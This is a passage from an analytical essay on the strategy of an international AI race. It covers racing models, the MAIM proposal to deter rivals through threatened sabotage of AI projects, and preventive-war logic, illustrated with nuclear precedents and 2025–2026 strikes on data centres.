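Fear of the rival matters again in Tan's model when a player thinks its own AI would be safer. Suppose the player gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's only 40%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 140. If it counts as a loss of 2,000, the advantage rises to 240, so the player most worried about catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan calls the increase a "saviour premium". It also weakens the case for waiting, because the player should now deploy if the chance that its rival will go first is above 76%, rather than 92%.

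Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead has this structure. The claim could be true of one side, but each side can believe it of the other, and then both hurry. Outside experts could partly test a rival's safety practices, unlike its future intentions. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment solutions, which would help because the premium shrinks as the less careful side improves.

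### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They study countries deciding whether to start a race, while he studies players near the end of one. But the two models agree when the rival is certain to race, because the shared cost also cancels out in the right-hand column of the earlier table. The models differ because Abraham and colleagues allow that the rival might hold back.

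| Model | When a more hostile estimate of the rival changes the choice |
|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The leader takes fewer precautions, unless it is far ahead |
| Abraham and colleagues, low shared cost | Never, because the country races anyway |
| Abraham and colleagues, high shared cost | When the rival seems too likely to accelerate, or its victory too harmful |
| Katzke and Futerman | When the chance that the rival races is above 8 in 9, with their figures |
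| Roussel and colleagues | When *C* is moderate, but not when it is very low or very high |
| Tan, original assumptions | Never, unless the rival also seems more careless |
| Tan, if waiting makes the AI safer | When the rival is almost certain to deploy first |

Calling a rival "hostile" can mean that it is likely to race, that it would treat the loser badly, or that it would be careless. Evidence for one of these beliefs is not evidence for the others. A rival that seeks security may be very likely to race out of fear, and an aggressor may be extremely careful with an AI it hopes to use for conquest.

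The models also differ in how they treat a rival who is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates the whole danger, so a second adds nothing. For Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins, so a careful state improves everyone's chances by staying in contention without cutting corners. This difference can change whether racing is the better choice. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, with *c* at 40, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 20 by accelerating and −4 by holding back. If a second reckless country doubled the shared cost, accelerating would bring −20, and holding back would be better.

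These calculations all assume that a government's choice has no influence on what its rival does at the same moment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this influence is one of the strongest reasons not to race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs from racing to reflect its dangers and the doubtful value of winning. Each country then gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better than holding back if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't, so the lower payoffs alone do not justify restraint.

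The result changes if the rival responds to the government's choice. Suppose the rival will race with a probability of 70% if the government races and 30% if it holds back. Racing is then worth 1.6 on average and holding back 2.1. If the probability were 70% either way, holding back would be worth only 0.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. Restraint can lower the chance of a race only if the rival can see it, believes it will last, and does not treat it as an opportunity to get ahead.

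## Deciding whether to threaten sabotage

A government that does not want to race, or expects to lose, can try to stop its rival instead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed that states deter their rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

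### How the threat would work

The proposal starts from the fear that only one state will have superintelligence. That state could use the AI to dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the AI, and then everyone may die. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that promises would not help. Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States said its AI was for peaceful purposes. This is Mearsheimer's worry about future intentions, but even a state that trusts its rival's intentions has a reason to stop it, because the rival could lose control of the AI.

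A worried state would first spy on the rival's projects. If it found a threatening one, it would escalate from covert sabotage of training to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to tell each other what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to verify what the other is doing.

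Hendrycks and Khoja think governments are already close to this situation. They point out that spies and military hackers need little excuse to study a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. Most laboratories have poor security, the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. But under MAIM a state attacks before anyone has attacked it. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM requires AI projects that an enemy can destroy, while nuclear peace depended on forces that could survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American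 efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that was easier to verify.

### Finding a line to draw

A threat can restrain a rival only if the rival has some idea what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. He chose it because it is the most likely way for a small lead to become a decisive one.

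*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that a state could approach that line in very small steps. A laboratory that hands slightly more of its research to AI each month may never do anything on a particular day that seems to justify an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. David Abecassis raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. A company that trains a model to write ordinary software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't predict how much better, and they can add further abilities after training.

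Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, but nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, adds that Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, yet the uncertainty still restrains it. These examples are only partly reassuring, because both sides can see a blackout or an aircraft over the border, whereas two governments might disagree about whether an intelligence recursion had even begun.

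Whether to threaten sabotage also depends on how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might happen too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Delaney notes that very slow progress would undermine MAIM too, because a rival that could keep up would have no reason to attack. The threat therefore makes the most sense at intermediate speeds, when the leader pulls far ahead but the others have time to notice.

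MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily, but enforcing such limits would delay many harmless uses of AI.

### Knowing when a rival has crossed it

Governments can photograph data centres and count chips, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which they cannot see from outside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had built it with much less money and equipment than American companies used for their best models. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a state that fears sabotage might make its projects look less advanced than they are. Modern War Institute's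 *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

Spying can itself cause trouble. An agent who copies a laboratory's plans to see how close the laboratory is to superintelligence has also stolen information that would help build superintelligence, and the victim cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

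Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. If it has, analysts see warning signs 80% of the time. If it hasn't, they still see them 20% of the time, because a new cloud-computing programme can look much the same. A warning then raises the chance of a recursion to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, so roughly five warnings in six are false alarms. Now suppose the rival conceals its work, and analysts see warning signs 50% of the time if there is a recursion and 40% of the time if there isn't. A warning then raises the chance only to about 6%.

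| Chance that the rival has begun a recursion | Open projects | Concealed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 5% | 5% |
| After a warning | 17% | 6% |
| After finding nothing | 1% | 4% |

Concealment makes a warning mean less, but it also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring.

Whether to act on a 17% chance of a recursion depends on how well sabotage works. Suppose a recursion that nobody stops does a government 100 units of harm, and sabotage always brings retaliation that does 20. If sabotage never failed, it would be worthwhile when the chance of a recursion was above 20%. If it worked half the time, the chance would have to be above 40%. A government that weighed probabilities would therefore wait in both cases.

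If sabotage never failed, a government using maximin would attack without any warning, because its worst result would be −20, compared with −100 if it waited. But if sabotage can fail, the worst result of trying is −120, since the rival retaliates and then succeeds anyway. Maximin then favours waiting, however strong the evidence. An official who considers a missed breakthrough but not a failed attack will wrongly conclude that maximin favours attacking.

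Governments sometimes start to act on very poor evidence. According to CNN, as relayed by Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

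Arnold fears that uncertainty about a rival's progress could produce Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this uncertainty is dangerous but say any race to superintelligence would have this problem. In their view, the threat of sabotage would help by giving states leverage to demand inspections.

MIRI calls it circular to threaten sabotage in order to get inspections. A state can't threaten to attack a dangerous project unless it knows the project exists, and inspections are how it is supposed to find out. It could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, until the rival let inspectors in. But the rival would probably regard that as blackmail, and MIRI warns that it would be hard to trust anything the inspectors learned this way.

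### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

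Estimates of the delay vary greatly. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that international inspectors had found that Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew throughout 2010. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the worm might even have helped Iran by alerting it to weaknesses in its programme.

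Within months, Iran replaced the centrifuges that the Stuxnet worm had broken. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, roughly twice as many as before the attack. It had also begun enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, though it had started building Fordow before anyone discovered the worm. American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and for one that wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In 2015 Iran accepted inspections and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, so the sabotage may have given diplomacy more time. But the agreement collapsed, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants.

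Stuxnet is a better precedent for sabotage than for deterrence, because its makers wanted the Iranians to blame their own equipment. A state climbing the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would want its rival to know it had crossed a line.

AI projects may also recover faster. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can return to the last good copy of a model, so an attack that spoils a training run may delay them only briefly. Damage to hardware would last longer, but the chips are in many places and belong to different companies. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage because a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Such an attack would have little effect on the chips a rival already had.

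As of early December 2026, no case of a state sabotaging a rival's attempt to build advanced AI appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since both the saboteur and the victim might prefer to keep it secret. States have attacked data centres in wartime. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, not enforcing a limit on AI, but the attack showed how vulnerable data centres are.

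### Whether delay would deter anyone

A state might race even if it expected sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project to avoid an attack or continues and is attacked.

If superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would stop the project nine times in ten, trying to build it is worth 10 on average. Giving up is worth nothing, so the state will try unless it expects the attempt to bring more than 10 in harm. To deter it, a rival therefore has to threaten some harm beyond stopping the project. MIRI concludes that a state would probably have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which is much more likely to lead to war.

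Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping the project. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if a recursion was especially likely to provoke an attack. Limiting the threat to a recursion also partly answers Rehman and colleagues, because a state that avoided one could keep its ordinary AI industry. It would then have a lot to lose from an attack on data centres that served both ordinary AI and a recursion.

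### Retaliation, and sparing those who hold back

The threat has to be both believable and painful, and a saboteur has to consider how its victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The problem is worse for strikes on buildings. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

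*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, considers how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AI. Cyberattacks might be safer, since Stokes suggests that they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

A saboteur could also try to avoid retaliation by staying hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. But they also want early attacks to serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line, and the rival can hardly take that warning if it doesn't know who attacked it or whether its equipment simply broke.

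A state that holds back also needs to believe that others will leave it alone, because if it expects sabotage either way it might as well race. This assurance is hard to give. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret. He saw this slow both sides' AI development but never stop it. The two countries' best models are also only months apart, so a delay could change which country is ahead. The country behind would therefore be tempted to sabotage the leader even if the leader had not crossed any line.

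Delaney estimated how likely it is that MAIM describes what will happen, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

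The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases there would be a war, and in the rest the United States would keep building despite the damage. Someone who favours MAIM has to judge whether a slower race is worth that risk. Delaney thinks reasonable people will disagree, because the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower race would help make AI safe, and how they feel about a future shared with China.

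### Hiding and hardening

A state that expects sabotage will harden its laboratories against it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a rival hardens its projects anyway and refuses to negotiate or accept inspections, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

A rival's decision to harden its laboratories is weak evidence of hostility, though refusing every offer of inspection may be good evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival is an aggressor, that an aggressor would harden its laboratories 90% of the time, and that a security-seeker under threat would do so 70% of the time. If the rival hardens its laboratories, the chance that it is an aggressor rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.56), or about 24%. The evidence is so weak because the threat of sabotage gives a security-seeker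 a reason to harden its laboratories too.

Security measures that keep out saboteurs also keep out thieves, including terrorists who want to steal a dangerous model. Yet Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race, because weaker security would let rivals see more and make cyberattacks more effective. A government that followed this advice would also make its most dangerous technology easier to steal.

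Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. A RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly favours resilience over winning the race or restricting progress. Hardened data centres would not protect a country from a rival's superintelligence, but Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single breakthrough will give one side absolute control. If he is wrong, a frightened government would still want to stop its rival and would have fewer ways to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that once AI projects can resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence through threats to attack them would depend on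 missiles alone.

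## Deciding whether to strike first

If AI laboratories become too well protected to sabotage, a government determined to stop its rival may consider a preventive strike. According to political scientists' standard explanation of such strikes, states may launch them even when neither side has aggressive aims.

### Promises about future power

War is expensive, so two rational governments should prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength to a fight over the same thing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. He thought the lack of a higher authority to stop them from fighting was not a sufficient explanation. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

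Suppose a state and its rival both want something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting a war. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the state can expect 50 − 15, or 35. But the rival is growing stronger and will later have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 90 − 15, or 75, from a war, so it would accept nothing less in a bargain. That would leave the state at most 25, which is less than 35, so it does better by attacking now.

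If the rival's chance of winning will rise only to 70%, the rival could expect 55 from a later war and the state could keep up to 45, so peace can hold. The threshold is 80%, because a rise of 30 percentage points is worth as much to the rival as the two sides together would lose by fighting.

In this example, fear of what the rival will be able to do is enough to cause a war, even if the rival neither wants one nor dislikes the state. The rival might sincerely promise to leave the state 40, but once it was stronger, it could take more, and so could a later government that had never made the promise. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that would make their owner stronger, such as strategic territory. In each case, power can shift too far and too fast for a bargain to survive.

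The arithmetic leaves out concessions that the rival could make today. If the rival gave the state something worth more than 10 that it could never take back, the state would end up with more than 35 without fighting. The rival should prefer this, since it would keep almost 65 instead of the 35 it could expect from a war now. But a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could later take back almost anything it had given.

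A worst-case view of the rival makes war much more likely. The figures of 25 and 45 are the most the state could keep, and they assume that the stronger rival would settle for what it could have won by fighting. A government that assumes the worst expects the rival to take everything it can without provoking a war. If the rival's chance of winning is expected to rise to 70%, the state could get only 30 − 15 = 15 by fighting later, so it expects to keep only 15 and attacks now. It would attack even if it expected a rise of only one percentage point. If it expected to keep an amount halfway between this minimum and the maximum, it would tolerate a rise of 15 points.

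Rivals can tolerate slow changes in power more easily than fast ones. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* raised the possibility that the United States and China could fight as China's economy overtook America's. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy passed America's about a decade ago, and neither country attacked the other. Nuclear weapons made war extremely dangerous for both, and no single year's growth was large enough to be worth fighting over. An intelligence explosion might compress decades of such change into months.

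### How likely an attack over AI is

The most detailed study of this question comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described their framework in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, it has four variables:

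- **The expected shift in power.** If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. If AI improves itself and changes the military balance within months, the state may expect to be behind permanently.
- **Whether an attack would work.** Bombing is more tempting if progress depends on a few enormous data centres than if a country has many, spread out and protected.
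- **What an attack would cost.** Between the United States and China, the largest possible cost is nuclear war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government that expects its rival to attack or blackmail it later has less reason to preserve the peace now.

A government that assumes the worst about a rival's intentions treats a future conflict as certain, whatever the evidence. It then sees war today as a war it would otherwise have to fight later, on worse terms.

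A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats an unexpected finding: a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes sense because a country that has AGI knows what it can do and may have better weapons to attack with, while a country that is behind has to risk a war over something nobody has yet built. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to fear an American attack even if they never threaten to attack. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes wrote that in some circumstances Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres before China develops AGI.

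Katzke and Futerman think the danger is much greater. In their view, a nuclear-armed rival might strike American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They suggest that having non-nuclear options could make a strike more likely, because a non-nuclear attack might seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

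They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its project, but the electricity, equipment and people involved would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could risk being careful.

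Much of the disagreement is about what leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, because they are criticising people who want to race for that reason. The RAND study does not assume that leaders believe this, but finds that attacks are most likely if they do, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

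Doubt about the technology can prevent a war even when suspicion of the rival is strong. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a threatened state holds back as long as the chance that the leading AI state will dominate it is no more than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 15 from war and 100 from domination, the threshold is 15%. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will gain that advantage if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 12.5%, so China waits. If China assumes the worst, that the United States would certainly use the advantage against it, and keeps its other two estimates the same, the chance rises to 25% and China attacks.

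Clark concludes from this that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant would also prevent them from preparing for loss of control. Leaders are hearing more about AI's potential anyway. The *Qiushi* essay on intelligence explosions, for example, appeared after the RAND study, so a low estimate that depends on leaders' scepticism needs regular checking.

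RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") notes that uncertainty can make the danger from a rival's AI seem greater, but can also discourage leaders from taking an enormous risk before they know how large or close that danger is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity is the greatest danger and that reaching AGI quickly and openly might be safer. The commitment problem suggests caution about this, because a faster arrival could also shift power more suddenly.

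Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing and protecting data centres, which would make an attack less likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman point out that a secret project in one heavily guarded place, on the model of the Manhattan Project, would be easier to destroy in a single attack.

### The wars the United States decided against

In the first two decades of the Cold War, two communist powers hostile to the United States, the Soviet Union and China, developed their first nuclear weapons. For several years after the Second World War, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States was still far ahead. The argument continued after the first Soviet test in 1949. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the Truman administration disowned his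 speech. The air force then suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had said he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

Officials had practical as well as moral objections. In the late 1940s the United States probably had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In terms of the example, officials expected the Soviet Union to become much stronger, but they thought the losses from a war would be far greater than 15.

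The debate about China was more secret. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about taking action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided that the United States should not attack alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese weapons would not greatly change the balance of power, and that bombing the sites would probably only delay the programme.

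Those who feared the worst could point to Mao Zedong's remark that nuclear war might kill half of humanity and still leave socialism victorious. Yet China built a small arsenal and was cautious with it, and in 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations. An attack in 1964 would have made an enemy of a country that the United States soon wanted as a partner against Moscow. The outcome shows that a rival's most alarming statements can be a poor guide to what it will do. It does not prove that waiting was the right decision, since a government can take a bad risk and be lucky.

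### Osirak and its effect on Iraq

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. The attack took minutes and Iraq did not retaliate militarily, so many people regard it as the model of a successful preventive strike.

Historical research has made the attack's success less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort before the attack was unfocused. International inspectors and French technicians were also in a position to notice if Iraq misused the reactor. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed to a secret and much larger programme based on enriching uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and American intelligence had missed much of the work.

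Defenders of Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor can argue that Saddam might have sought a bomb anyway and that the reactor would have given him a second route to one. No one can know what would have happened without the attack. But the attack did not end Iraq's programme, and it moved the work to places where outsiders were less able to see it. AI developers could hide their work more easily, because computing can be spread among ordinary buildings more easily than a reactor can.

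Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 had a better result than its earlier bombing of one in Iraq. Syria did not rebuild the reactor, and a civil war began there four years later. Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help and lacked Iraq's money and scientists. China's AI industry has far more of both than Iraq did.

### Iraq in 2003 and the one percent doctrine

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration changed American strategy by promising to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, according to a RAND study for the air force. The administration was particularly concerned about terrorists and states that might supply them with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It called the strategy pre-emption, but much of what it had in mind was preventive.

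According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney stated the most extreme version of this reasoning in November 2001. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine". It is an almost pure worst-case assumption, though Cheney was not talking about Iraq.

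Suppose that intervening against a threat does 20 units of harm and always works. If there is a 1% chance that the threat is real, intervening is worthwhile only if the threat would do more than 2,000 units of harm. A government that treats a 1% chance as a certainty would intervene against a threat that would do only 21. If its estimates were accurate, about 99 of every 100 such interventions would be against threats that did not exist.

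Some threats are bad enough to justify action even if their probability is only 1%. A 1% chance of a nuclear bomb in a city might justify questioning a few scientists, but that doesn't mean it would justify invading a country. The one percent doctrine also treats only the danger of doing nothing as certain. In 2003 there was much more than a 1% chance that an occupation of Iraq would go badly, and an official who treated that as a certainty would have opposed the invasion.

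After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American inspectors concluded that the country had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had been evasive partly because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was, but American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. An AI developer that concealed a disappointing project from its competitors could lead them to make the same mistake.

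### Iran in 2025 and afterwards

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without one. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but it was preventive because it was aimed at what Iran might soon be able to do.

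An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. As at Osirak, the attackers destroyed equipment but became less able to track what remained.

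By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. In July, President Trump declared a ceasefire over, and Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported ten consecutive nights of American strikes. The later fighting had causes besides the strikes of 2025, including attacks on shipping, but the 2025 strikes did not produce a lasting settlement. A government that plans one preventive strike on a rival's AI should consider whether it would have to keep striking.

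### Which nuclear programmes other states attack

In a 2010 article covering 1941 to 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if the two had fought before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. They conclude that governments consider attacking when they feel especially threatened by a particular country, not whenever anyone seeks a bomb.

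All three conditions hold if the United States is the potential attacker and China the target. The two countries fought in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and their foreign policies often conflict. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. China and the United States can both retaliate with theirs, so the pattern may show which governments will be tempted to attack an AI project, but not that they will attack. The closest precedent is from 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them.

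### Data centres under fire

In March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened other American technology companies in the region, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. In July, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but CNBC could not verify the claim.

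In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain as still offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively out of service.

Drones can therefore put a large data centre out of action for half a year or more, which is longer than the current gap between the best American and Chinese models. But Amazon announced the permanent loss only of resources and data that customers had kept exclusively in the damaged zone. A developer that stored copies of its model elsewhere could resume work wherever it had enough chips. An attacker would have to hit many sites at about the same time to stop a leading AI power, and would find it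 hard to present such an attack as limited. Iran was also retaliating in a war that had already begun, so its attacks provide little evidence about whether a government would start a war over AI.

### Taiwan's chip factories

A war over AI might begin in Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American companies use to train AI, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

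China could hurt the American AI industry without capturing Taiwan's chip factories, since a blockade or a few missiles could stop production. Capturing the factories in working order would be much harder, because they depend on foreign machines, software, materials and engineers. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. In the Intelligence Rising games, by contrast, China often invaded to seize the factories.

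American export controls may have weakened one reason for China not to attack Taiwan. If China could buy the best Taiwanese chips freely, it would lose a great deal by destroying the factories that make them. The less access it has, the more the loss would fall on the United States and its allies. But a war over Taiwan would bring sanctions, damage China's trade and risk a nuclear exchange, and China would still face these consequences even if it could make all its own chips.

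Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would also be a slow way to stop an AI project, because it would cut off future chips but leave the ones already installed in American data centres. It would make most sense to a Chinese government that expected superintelligence to take several more years and much more hardware. If Beijing thought the United States was a few weeks away, an attack would come too late.

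## The same decision between AI companies

AI companies face a similar choice, though they cannot bomb each other's data centres. Each has to decide how fast to develop AI without knowing how careful its competitors will be or what they would do with a stronger system.

### How companies differ from states

Companies in the same country are subject to the same government. If one steals another's models, the victim can sue, and the government can stop either of them. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. No authority could impose such limits on both the United States and China.

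Losing is also less serious for a company than for a state. A defeated state may lose its independence, while the owners of a failed company lose money and its engineers find other jobs. The losses are no longer limited in this way if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage or loses control of its AI. Courts would be little help then, because they mostly award compensation after the harm is done.

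AI companies know more about each other than hostile states do. Engineers move between competitors, and anyone can test a product once it is on sale. But the strongest models may never go on sale. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

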